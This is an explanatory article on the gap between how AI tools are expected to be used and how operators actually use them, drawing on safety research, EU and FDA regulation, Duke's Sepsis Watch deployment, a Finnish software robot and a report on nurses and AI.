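# Work-as-imagined and work-as-done around AI tools in operational settings

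## What do "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" mean?

Work-as-imagined and work-as-done are terms from safety research and ergonomics, the study of people at work. Work-as-imagined is how designers, managers and procedure writers suppose people do a job. Work-as-done is how people actually do it, with the time, staff and equipment they have that day. Researchers have used them in aviation, nuclear power and health care, and the terms apply equally to workplaces that have brought in artificial intelligence (AI) tools. There, the vendor that built the tool and the managers who bought it imagine the work, and operators do it. An operator is anyone who uses an AI tool, or carries out its output, as part of their job, such as a nurse who answers an alert or a courier who drives a route that software has chosen.

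In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool for a ward. The tool reads each patient's recorded vital signs, estimates the risk that the patient is about to deteriorate, and sends an alert to the nurse's phone when the risk is high. The procedure requires the nurse to open the alert within five minutes, go to the bedside and take fresh vital signs, record in the tool that she has assessed the patient, and phone the doctor if the risk score is still above a set limit.

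In practice, she might be on a night shift with nine patients, one of them confused and trying to climb out of bed. She reads the alert in the corridor and remembers that the patient it flagged had just walked back from the bathroom when a colleague took his pulse. She taps "assessed" to stop the phone buzzing, deals with the confused patient, and checks on the flagged patient twenty minutes later.

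### Where the terms come from

The observation predates the English terms. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, credits it to French ergonomics, particularly *L'analyse du travail*, a 1955 book by André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge. French-speaking ergonomists distinguished *le travail prescrit*, the work an organisation lays down, from *le travail réalisé*, the work people carry out. Ombredane and Faverge held that a task's requirements shift while someone is doing it, so workers have to find their own cues for following the changes, according to a passage reproduced in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work. The nurse's memory of the bathroom trip is such a cue, and no procedure required her to look for it.

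Later writers, among them the psychologists Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc in 1983, recast the distinction as one between task and activity. The task is what the organisation sets. *Prevention, social emancipation, and paradigmatic transition*, a history of Brazilian research on accidents, explains that it includes the design of the technology and the workstation as well as management's demands for output, quality and conduct. The activity is what the worker does in response, including the reasoning behind the visible behaviour, so a video of the nurse's tap would show only part of her activity.

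The French tradition long treated the two as opposites. In a 2005 history of the concept of activity, François Daniellou notes that ergonomists only fully worked out much later that prescription is part of real work. The five-minute limit is part of the nurse's real work because she has to deal with it, just as she has to deal with the confused patient.

In the United States, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman reached a related conclusion by studying how people used a photocopier. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* recounts how she arrived as a doctoral student in 1979 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where customer service managers had come for help with a large new machine. Its advertisements showed a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users need only press a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman had one installed at the centre and filmed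 colleagues trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, and they had trouble too. She concluded that the difficulty lay in making sense of any unfamiliar device, and that users would still have to do this however much the instructions improved.

Suchman's colleagues meanwhile built an "intelligent" help system for the copier, which used the AI of the time to model the user's goals and plans and offer guidance to match. Suchman analysed people using it and found that the machine had access only to actions that changed its own state, and not to users' puzzled looks or their talk with each other. She drew the general lesson in her 1987 book, *Plans and Situated Actions*. In the 1985 report behind it, she argues that a plan resembles a map, because a mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain that the traveller will be looking at. By her own account, she closely studied people following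 instructions and did not observe the copier in ordinary office work. The same limit on access still applies on the ward, where the tool registers a nurse's tap but nothing of what she knows about her patient.

The English terms spread through resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how work systems cope when conditions depart from the plan. Hollnagel is their best-known advocate, and some recent papers credit him with introducing the concept, though he traces it back to 1955. He adds an explanation of why some gaps between imagined and actual work are harder to close than others. People also imagine their own work, for example when they make a list in the morning. If the day goes differently, they notice at once and adjust either the list or the work. Hollnagel calls this egocentric work-as-imagined. Allocentric work-as-imagined concerns other people's work, at another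 time and in another place, and the correction fails because those imagining the work learn of the mismatch late or never. An example is a vendor writing instructions for a ward it has never visited.

### What people write down and what they tell

In a 2016 essay, Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works on air traffic safety, added two more terms, work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed. Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes the essay at length. Work-as-prescribed is the formal version of work in laws, procedures, checklists and job descriptions. Work-as-disclosed is what people tell others about their work, which depends on who is asking and what may happen to the person who answers.

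A consultant surgeon's anecdote in *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection from the air traffic safety magazine HindSight, shows all four. A laser safety supervisor from a distant site writes a policy for an operating theatre without knowing how the local team works. The team works around the policy where it is impractical. When the supervisor visits, the staff assure him that everyone follows the rules exactly. If an accident happens, the hospital holds the staff to the policy even though nobody was following it.

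The distinction affects how evidence should be read. In *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*, Petersson, Määttä and colleagues (2026) sorted their material on patient representatives in Swedish health policy into the four categories. The policy documents yielded mostly work-as-imagined and the nine interviews mostly work-as-disclosed. Only the observation of two meetings showed any work-as-done, and that view was limited. Interviews about an AI tool and the tool's own logs also record what people disclose, which may differ from what they did. On the invented ward, the log shows an assessment within five minutes because that is what the nurse reported to the tool.

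### Why the gap never closes

Procedures have to leave things out, because nobody can anticipate every circumstance and a procedure that covered them all would be too long to use. Hollnagel argues that every work-as-imagined depends on a "World-as-Imagined", the set of conditions that the planner takes for granted. Chip factories and drug manufacturers can keep those conditions nearly constant, at considerable cost. Most other industries can't, and he doubts that it would even be desirable for some of them. *Integrated System Design*, a paper on designing workplaces for adaptation, argues that if real conditions never quite match the expected ones, the recommended sequence of steps may not be the safest way to handle a particular case.

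Time is also a factor. In a slide presentation, Hollnagel (2017) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which time to think (recognising the situation, choosing, planning) competes with time to do. Organisations ask for both and rarely say which should take priority. A pharmacist in the *HindSight* collection describes how this affects nurses. Guidelines require them to prepare an intravenous injection immediately before giving it, but when they are short of staff and have very sick patients, they may prepare doses early or keep an unused dose for later instead of throwing it away as they should.

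Written procedures also go out of date. An intensive care doctor writing in the same collection counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. About 28 per cent were out of date, and people, including the authors, had opened nearly 19 per cent of them fewer than five times. This is one doctor's count in one hospital organisation, but it shows how far written procedures can drift from the work without anybody objecting.

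### Which side is right?

For much of the twentieth century, managers followed Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which set out to prescribe work in as much detail as possible and treated any departure from the prescription as a loss. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* recounts how the sociotechnical school at London's Tavistock Institute instead proposed less prescription and more room for work groups to run themselves. Hollnagel considers it misleading to ask which side is right. Because work keeps changing, he wants managers to find out what shapes it and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force the work to fit the plan or rewrite the plan to copy the work.

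That leaves open who sets the limits, and he plainly sympathises with the people doing the work. The *HindSight* anecdotes are a useful corrective because they support both sides. An anaesthetist describes patients with a ruptured aorta, for whom teams shorten the standard safety steps because the patient is bleeding to death. Investigators may reprimand the team for this if the patient dies, but often nobody even notes it if the patient lives. On the other side, a consultant nurse reports that practitioners almost always push too much air into patients' lungs during resuscitation without realising it, even though they know that doing so is harmful. Here the guideline is right, and the case also counts against Hollnagel's claim that people quickly notice when their own work departs from what they intended.

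Judging whether a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is good or bad takes more evidence than the gap itself. Safety researchers could interpret the gap as a sign of resilience, a work system's ability to keep functioning safely when conditions differ from those planned for. They could also interpret it as normalized deviance, a departure from a safety rule that comes to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. The nurse's twenty-minute delay could be an example of either.

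### Words for what operators do

The most common word for a departure is "workaround", which means deliberately departing from the intended way of using a system in order to get the work done. *A chronology of definitions*, a textbook chapter, traces the research back to the computer scientist Les Gasser. In 1986, he described how people respond to what he called resource slip, a shortage or poor fit in the things a task needs, such as time, technology or attention. One response was working around, which meant using computing in ways its designers had not intended, or avoiding it and doing the work by other means.

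Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, widened the idea of a workaround to any goal-driven change to an existing work system that gets past an obstacle, including one that management put there. He excluded mistakes and accidents, which have no goal. The term doesn't imply approval, since a workaround may be ethical, doubtful or fraudulent. In one of his examples, call-centre staff typed dummy data into compulsory fields to reach an insurance quote, which damaged some customer records. In another, nursing-home staff defeated an ordering system's check on excessive doses by entering several smaller doses of the same drug, when they could have asked the doctor or pharmacist whether the full dose was safe.

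Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers had applied the word "workaround" to different phenomena, and they question some of the resulting theory for that reason. Narrower terms help. On the ward, the nurse's early tap on "assessed" is a workaround, while tapping the wrong patient's name would have been a slip.

Suppose she also never opens the tool for patients just back from surgery, because their scores always run high, but consults it for everyone else. This is selective non-use, which means choosing not to consult an available tool in some cases or conditions while using it in others. Gasser would have counted it as working around. It needs its own name because it is easy to confuse with an override, which is a decision to act against the tool's output after seeing it. The nurse overrides the tool when she reads a high score, examines the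 patient, finds him comfortable and does not ring the doctor. In that case she has at least weighed the score, whereas in selective non-use she never sees it.

Before trusting a reassuringly low score, she asks the patient a question and listens for whether he can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. This is an informal check, which is a test of the tool's output that operators devise themselves and that no procedure requires.

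Other work goes on around the tool. The nurse has to ask a colleague to sit with the confused patient before she can answer the alert, and later she explains to a new doctor what the score means. The sociologist Anselm Strauss called this articulation work, the coordinating, adjusting and explaining that makes separate tasks fit together and that job descriptions rarely mention. Susan Leigh Star (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people see work only through indicators. If the hospital's indicator is the number of alerts answered on time, it doesn't capture the colleague's work at the bedside.

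Closely related is repair work, which mends routines, relations and information flows that a new tool has disrupted. Before the hospital bought the tool, the night doctor came by at ten to ask which patients were worrying the nurses. He stopped coming after the alerts began, so the nurse now messages him at ten with the names of patients who worry her and whom the tool has not flagged.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm in combination with other circumstances. The early tap creates one because the record shows an assessment that has not happened. Usually the nurse gets to the patient and no harm follows. If an emergency keeps her away and the next shift trusts the record, nobody looks at him. A design-time hazard analysis, a developer's or hospital's structured search for possible harms before deployment, will catch this hazard only if someone taking part thinks of the early tap.

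### What AI tools add

Almost everything in the ward example so far could have happened with an ordinary alarm. AI tools make this older problem harder in a few ways, one of which is that their output varies. A generative model, which writes text or code, can answer the same request differently each time, so checking one answer gives little assurance about the next. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, argues that such output is easy to reuse but often of uncertain correctness, and that this changes what workers have to coordinate, document and justify.

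Operators often cannot inspect the reasons for a model's output either. The nurse sees a number but can't tell whether it came from the pulse after the bathroom trip and can be discounted, or whether the model detected something she has missed. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), an organisation that treats AI simply as a powerful tool assumes that its functions are reliable, so it sets aside no time for seeking explanations, exploring the tool's limits or contributing to its further development. This keeps organisational effort low but may leave the user overwhelmed.

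Users also take on some of the work of finishing the product. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, describe a university project in which non-technical staff were meant to query a spending log using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The log would have grown past 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. A team member wrote a program to condense the data into short reports that Copilot could read, then spent further effort dealing with managers who resisted the project. The paper describes both tasks as articulation work and the workaround as completing a tool that was unfinished by design, though the authors concede that the result was a shadow system outside official control. This is one insider's account of their own project, so it doesn't show how common such labour is.

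Updates may matter most for safety. The quirks of older software didn't change, so operators could learn them once. But vendors retrain and replace AI models, sometimes with no visible change on the screen. The nurse ignores high scores after surgery because they were meaningless in the version she learned. An update could make those scores important without any warning on her phone.

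## What do design analyses and vendor documents assume about operators?

Before the nurse in the ward example gets her first alert, the manufacturer has described users like her, without having met her, to work out how the tool could cause harm. A regulator may have read that description, and the hospital has received instructions based on it. These documents are the most detailed written form of work-as-imagined.

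### The documents

The shortest vendor document is the intended-use statement, which sets out what the tool is for, who should use it and on which patients. Regulators use it to decide which rules apply. The instructions for use describe how the hospital should run the tool, what its limits are and what staff should do with its output.

Manufacturers of medical devices carry out a use-related risk analysis. They list the tasks users perform, assess how each could go wrong and how bad the harm would be, and then change the design or add warnings. The usual standard, IEC 62366-1, describes a process for dealing with the risks of correct use and of use errors (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2015). Under a companion standard, ISO 14971, manufacturers also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", use they did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

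Failure mode and effects analysis is an older method that can contribute to this. Analysts go through a system or task step by step and write down how each step could fail, what would follow and what would prevent it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists it in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as a way to find critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if the user did them wrong or skipped them. For the ward tool, one entry might be "nurse does not open alert", with late treatment as the effect and a repeat alert as the safeguard. The analysis would probably leave out asking a colleague to sit with the confused patient, because that isn't one of the tool's steps.

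System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from control instead of failure. Analysts map who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives, then ask when it would be dangerous for the controller to take an action, omit it, mistime it or stop it too early. STPA treats a human controller as having a mental model of the process that may be wrong or out of date. An analyst could therefore ask what the nurse believes about high scores after surgery, but would need to know already that nurses have beliefs about them.

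A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for the ward tool might claim that nurses assess flagged patients within five minutes and cite the tool's log as proof. The claim would then depend on whether a nurse who taps "assessed" in the corridor has actually assessed the patient.

### What the law asks for

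The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, roughly the company that develops the tool, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. (The Act uses "operator" for such organisations, not for their workers.) Article 13 in the European Commission's text requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy found in testing, risks from foreseeable misuse, and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also describe any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed. They go to the deployer, such as a hospital, and the article does not specify how much of this information reaches workers such as nurses.

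Article 14 in the Commission's text requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to override it. Under European law, then, a good design allows for selective non-use and overrides. For certain biometric identification systems, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

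Article 26 in the Commission's text requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The hospital still decides how to organise its own resources, so the article sets no limit on how many patients the nurse has while she oversees the tool.

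None of the three articles applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an existing ward tool outside these rules for years.

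According to the recitals of the same amendment, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience have none. If staff come to depend on a convenience feature to spot patients in danger, their reliance doesn't by itself make the feature a safety component, because the definition depends on the provider's purpose.

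US law excludes software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on it. FDA reasons in its current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that automation bias, which increases under urgency, can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them.

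The ward tool would probably remain a regulated device for that reason. FDA's examples of regulated software include a function that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is a law firm's commentary on a version issued three weeks earlier. It concludes that the revision kept many existing policies, even though FDA's commissioner presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation.

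### Six recurring assumptions

Six assumptions about the operator recur across these laws and methods, some explicit and others needed for the safeguards to work.

1. The operator sees every output. An analyst who counts an alert as a safeguard takes it for granted that somebody will read it.
2. The operator has time to judge it. FDA treats time as scarce when the task is urgent, but a nurse with nine patients may have no time to review an unhurried recommendation either.
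3. The operator judges independently of the tool and of workload. The European remedy for automation bias is awareness and the American one is information about the basis for the advice. Neither gives her fewer patients.
4. The operator can override at no cost. Article 14 secures the ability to override, but does not deal with the explanation she may have to write afterwards or the blame if she turns out to be wrong.
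5. The operator is the person who acts. FDA's fourth criterion concerns one professional who reads a recommendation and makes a decision, whereas on the ward the nurse reads the score and a doctor orders the treatment.
6. The operator reports deviations. A manufacturer can learn from use after release only if somebody tells it what happened or the tool records it.

A designer could fairly object that several of these are requirements rather than predictions. Article 26, for example, obliges the hospital to choose competent overseers rather than assuming that it has them. The problem arises when a risk analysis assumes the requirement has been met. If the analyst rates a wrong score as tolerable because the nurse will catch it, that rating is justified only if she actually does, and permission to override the tool isn't enough to ensure that.

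### The assumptions in a model label

FDA's guidance on decision support outlines labelling for three hypothetical products that would meet its fourth criterion. One product takes a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and lists treatment options based on practice guidelines. The label identifies the intended user and patients, explains in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines. The output shows how the patient's details match the guidelines and whether any expected information was missing.

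The second assumption appears almost word for word in FDA's outline, which says that the use is not time-critical and that the professional should have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. The same phrase appears in the other two outlines, which cover software that ranks chemotherapy drugs and software that analyses how far patients with lung disease walk each day. In the chemotherapy case, the professional also needs time to assess the clinical studies behind the ranking, but a manufacturer can state that there is sufficient time without finding out how long appointments last.

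The third assumption is the label's stated purpose, which is to let professionals rely "on their own judgment". The first and fifth are implicit, since a single professional receives the list and makes the decision. The outline doesn't address the burden of choosing an option that the software left out, and it includes no instruction for the doctor to report that colleagues have stopped reading the list. A real vendor's instructions may contain more. Still, the outline indicates what FDA thinks is enough to support independent review, and FDA adds only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to check that the review is possible. The notice about missing information is useful because it shows the doctor something about this patient's recommendation that she could not otherwise see.

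Some evidence also suggests that developers want different things from a tool than its users do. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits, such as speed or explainability, an AI system should have for particular tasks. They then had a language model read news reports of workplace incidents and judge whether a trait workers did not want had caused each one. Of the 214 incidents they could match to a surveyed task, they attributed about 83 per cent to such a mismatch. They traced 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks to developers' preferences.

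Those percentages are unreliable because a language model judged from press reports whether an incident would still have happened with a different design, and the developers in the survey had not necessarily built the systems involved. The survey answers are more useful here. Developers tended to favour speed, while workers tended to favour explanation, which operators need if they are supposed to judge the output independently.

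### Do these analyses ever consider adaptation?

Design analyses and vendor documents sometimes model how operators adapt. FDA's 2016 guidance lists inappropriate user habits that the manufacturer anticipated but did not design against as a source of use-related hazards. FDA also says that many use errors come to light only when someone simulates and observes the use of a device, so it advises manufacturers to give more weight to the severity of a possible harm than to its probability. Its recommended methods include interviews, contextual inquiry (watching and questioning users where they work), tests during development and a final validation test. FDA issued a revised edition in August 2026, and the consultancy Emergo by UL reports that these core expectations have not changed.

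STPA can also cover the ways operators adapt. "Nurse records the assessment before making it" counts as an unsafe control action, and an analyst who has spent a night on the ward might well include it.

This kind of testing is good at finding a misread number, an alarm nobody notices or a button that people press by mistake. It may also reveal a shortcut, if the simulated shift is busy enough to provoke one. It is much less likely to reveal a habit that takes weeks of false alarms to form, or an arrangement between the nurse and the night doctor. Participants in a simulation are usually new to the tool and know somebody is watching.

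Deliberate departures from normal use raise a separate difficulty because the standards can classify them as "abnormal use". IEC says its process can identify the risks of such use but does not assess or mitigate them. The Johner Institute, a medical device regulation consultancy, divides the definition into three conditions: the user deliberately acts or refrains from acting, this violates normal use, and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the interface. The institute is puzzled that the definition includes the third condition.

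That condition determines whether the manufacturer has to address the early tap on "assessed". The risk looks controllable because the software could refuse the tap until the nurse enters a fresh pulse reading, so the analysis should cover it. But she could then enter the pulse her colleague took earlier. At some point the manufacturer will conclude that it has done all it reasonably can with the interface, and anything the nurse does deliberately after that is abnormal use.

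FDA's 2016 definition of abnormal use was narrower, covering violative or reckless use and sabotage. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* points out that manufacturers may disregard abnormal use in usability testing under either definition, which leaves them unsure what is in scope. FDA also defined a use error partly by a result that the user did not expect, but when the nurse taps "assessed", her phone stops buzzing, as she expected. Calling her reckless seems harsh, so her workaround could fall outside both categories. An analyst could avoid this by counting a missed deterioration as the unexpected result, but would first have to trace the consequences that far. The consultancy Research Collective notes that the August revision updated the definitions, so this criticism applies to the text that guided manufacturers for the previous ten years.

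Monitoring after release should catch what testing missed. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the EU's amending regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Hospitals must monitor too, but Article 26 requires them to do so based on the instructions for use. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. That duty doesn't clearly apply if the risk comes from a departure from the instructions that has not yet caused a serious incident.

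The hospital also has a reason not to report that nurses routinely tap early, because it must ensure that staff follow the instructions and would be reporting its own failure. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch injuries, breakdowns and falling accuracy sooner than it catches a workaround that usually turns out well. It may also miss informal checks that prevent harm, since a check that works leaves no incident to report.

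Manufacturers face some of these questions again when they update a device. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports on separate FDA guidance from May about what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device. If a modification affects critical tasks but the existing safeguards still work, a manufacturer can consider submitting a written rationale with objective evidence instead of a new validation test. For a retrained version of the ward tool, the evidence might show that nurses can read and answer the alerts as well as before, without revealing that they had learned to ignore high scores after surgery.

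## What extra work do hospital staff do to keep AI tools running?

Real nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina have done work like that of the nurse on the invented ward. On 5 November 2018, rapid response nurses there started reviewing patients with an AI tool called Sepsis Watch, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*. An anthropologist had been following the project since before the launch. The technology is now old, but the case shows in unusual detail the work people had to do before a prediction could help a patient.

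### From risk score to treatment

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within hours. No single test confirms it, and specialists reviewing the same cases often disagree about who has it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke developed sepsis, and that about one in ten of those died during their stay. The paper comes from the team that built and evaluated the tool.

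Every hour, their model scored each adult patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours, using the medical history, vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record. It combined a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, with a multi-task Gaussian process, a statistical method that can estimate values between irregular readings. The developers trained it on Duke's records because the clinicians expected a local model to do better than one from elsewhere.

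A rapid response nurse, who normally goes to patients who are suddenly getting worse, monitored the scores of emergency department patients on an iPad. Patients with a score above 60 per cent appeared in red, and those who already met the criteria for sepsis appeared in black. The nurse was not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis herself. She had to phone the emergency doctor in charge of each of these patients and pass on the risk category. If the doctor decided against treatment, the nurse moved the patient to a page headed "Screened". If the doctor agreed to treatment, the nurse moved the patient to a "Treatment" page and tracked the recommended steps until staff had completed them. Staff had to finish dozens of steps within six hours, and Duke's clinicians thought that hospitals failed at this follow-up more often than at spotting sepsis.

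Duke put a nurse between the Sepsis Watch model and the doctor because an earlier warning system had failed. That system showed pop-ups in the patient record, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a lower figure of 63 per cent. Some of the extra work around Sepsis Watch was therefore deliberate, since the designers gave one group of nurses the job of screening alerts to spare the emergency department the interruptions. They also avoided the assumption in FDA's guidance on decision support that the person who reads the output is the person who acts on it.

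### What the nurses added

The plan gave little detail on how to make the phone call. The nurses started leaving the app to read through the patient's record before they called. One person told the researchers this was "due diligence", because the doctor would ask questions. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that the design team had not specified this step.

Nurses phoned emergency doctors about risk scores that came without reasons. The doctors did not see the app, and during the first weeks some did not know that the project existed. At the chosen threshold, only about one in five high-risk flags was correct, and the nurses could not present a score of 60 per cent as a 60 per cent chance of sepsis.

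The developers had chosen not to explain the scores. They argued that users could not reliably follow how such a model gets from inputs to outputs, that the rules require the same treatment whatever the cause of the sepsis, and that doctors already rely on laboratory tests they don't fully understand. Their one-page "Model Facts" sheet for staff states that the model gives no rationale and that clinicians are expected to interpret its output alongside other clinical information, which in effect leaves the work of justification to the user. After the pilot, the team concluded that clinical decisions must be explainable even if the model's output is not, and that getting from the output to an explainable decision takes significant labour.

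The comparison with laboratory tests is reasonable but limited, because a doctor who orders a blood test already has a question in mind, whereas the nurse's call came unprompted. Reading the record for reasons also tells the nurse only why a clinician might suspect sepsis in this patient, which may have nothing to do with what raised the score. She could therefore make a false alarm more persuasive if she finds a plausible explanation in the chart, or sound doubtful about a correct one if the chart is unremarkable.

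The nurses also had to manage the doctors. Data & Society, the research institute that published the main study of this work, describes them mediating professional hierarchies and thinking strategically about how to communicate a risk score. Its summary of a later talk adds that they used what they knew of the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were in order to gauge their mood. This work took skill and involved a trade-off, because waiting for a better moment uses up time and the disease develops within hours.

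Nurses were forbidden to diagnose sepsis, yet they had to call doctors and suggest that a patient might have it, which was awkward because of their difference in rank. PS News (2023) reports that this challenge to the established power relations between doctors and nurses was one of the major issues the researchers found.

Over time the nurses became expert at assessing sepsis remotely, although nurses traditionally assess patients in person. Sendak and colleagues also found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later. The researchers see both changes as benefits of leaving room for professional judgment.

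### Does disruption always require repair?

The anthropologist, Madeleine Clare Elish, had done about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit before the launch. By the time the developers published their paper, she had done 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. She analysed this material using grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from what they find instead of fixing them beforehand. Her funding was separate from Duke's, but she co-authored the developers' paper.

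Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins turned this material into the Data & Society report *Repairing Innovation*. They argue that a new tool disrupts the organisation that adopts it. At Duke, Sepsis Watch disrupted social arrangements by changing who knew about a patient first, who could interrupt whom, and what a nurse could properly say to a doctor. Somebody has to repair these arrangements before the tool can work as intended, and at Duke the rapid response nurses did most of this. Elish and Watkins call it repair work and count it as part of the innovation. They object that institutions credit the people who conceive and build a system, typically in elite and masculine jobs, while the daily work of making it function goes unseen.

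They also make a much broader claim, in a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes: "Technology-driven innovation is disruptive; it will always require corresponding repair work". A study of one tool in one hospital cannot show that this is always true. The claim is also hard to disprove, since almost any adjustment that staff make to a new tool could count as a repair.

Duke prepared unusually well for its AI tool. The project took two and a half years, two of the nurses helped design the tool, and a committee met monthly to hear complaints from staff. Even so, the nurses had to invent a step that nobody had planned. A hospital that installs a finished product in a few weeks will probably need at least as much of this extra work.

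The contribution of this work to the results is difficult to measure. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that compliance with the three-hour part of the national sepsis treatment rules doubled after the launch. This before-and-after comparison comes from the developers and covers the model, the tracking app and the nurses' efforts together. It measures whether staff followed the rules, not whether more patients survived. Elish records that the team's goal was to manage sepsis better, not necessarily to reduce deaths.

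### A Finnish robot and its assistants

A much simpler tool in Finland needed a different kind of help. One of the country's 21 wellbeing services counties, the public bodies that run health and social care, bought a software robot in 2023 to improve its patient data. The robot followed fixed rules to imitate office tasks such as clicking, copying and sending emails. This is called robotic process automation, and it involved no AI. Two researchers watched the robot in use while they followed the county's data team, attending more than 70 weekly meetings and interviewing 13 people.

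Doctors and nurses often left out required entries, such as the patient's reason for seeking care, and part of the county's state funding depended on those data. A checklist found the errors each day, and every Sunday the robot emailed the staff responsible a count of their mistakes and a request to correct them. Managers expected this to relieve the data team and the "main users", staff in each unit who helped colleagues with the record system, often on top of their own jobs.

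The email didn't show which entry was wrong. The robot belonged to an outside supplier, and the county interpreted data protection law as barring it from handling patients' details, so it could not include a link. Recipients had to look up their errors in the checklist and then find them in the record system. Many contacted the main users instead, one of whom described the job as being the robot's robot. When the robot broke down, people sent emails on its behalf and answered colleagues who asked why their emails had stopped.

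The robot also had no authority. A senior doctor announced that he would not correct his entries because he did not know how, did not want to learn and had no time. The head of the data team then got approval from two top managers and wrote a stern letter in the robot's name. Some main users had expected the emails to fail and kept sending monthly lists of errors themselves. The number of errors did not fall significantly. Managers were more satisfied because the robot had got people talking about record-keeping, and one of them believed it sent personalised messages.

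Breakdowns caused only a small part of the extra work in Finland. Most of it arose while the robot was working as designed. "Articulation work" is a better name than "repair" for much of the main users' help, because a repair ends when the fault is fixed and their help had no end point. A manager estimating staffing would therefore need to count it as a permanent demand on somebody's time, not just as part of a difficult first few months.

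### Nurses and the scheduling software

More recent evidence from the United States covers more tools, but in less detail. For *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report published by the AI Now Institute on 16 November, Wells and Park (2026) drew on focus groups with nurses and on industry and news sources to list the AI tools a nurse might meet in a day. They refined the list in a workshop and left out older scoring systems whose points experts had set in advance. They then examined three products closely: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and the charting tools of Epic, a large supplier of electronic records.

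The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI. A remote "virtual nurse" whose name she never learns interrupts her while she is with a patient and sends her to another room. She also checks AI-written summaries and orders for mistakes. An on-screen AI nurse meant to help discharge patients cannot understand an older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at it. Susan had asked not to work this shift, but she spent the week looking for someone on staff who could override the scheduling system and found no one.

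A composite character can show what kinds of extra work exist, but not how often any one nurse does them. AI Now is also an advocacy institute. The AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes its health research as "action-oriented", and the nursing report treats AI as a marketing term and disputes that there is a shortage of nurses. Many of the nurses who took part belong to unions that are in dispute with hospitals over these tools. They are well placed to know what happens on a shift, but they don't represent all nurses. Concern about added work extends beyond AI Now. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, discussed it in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*.

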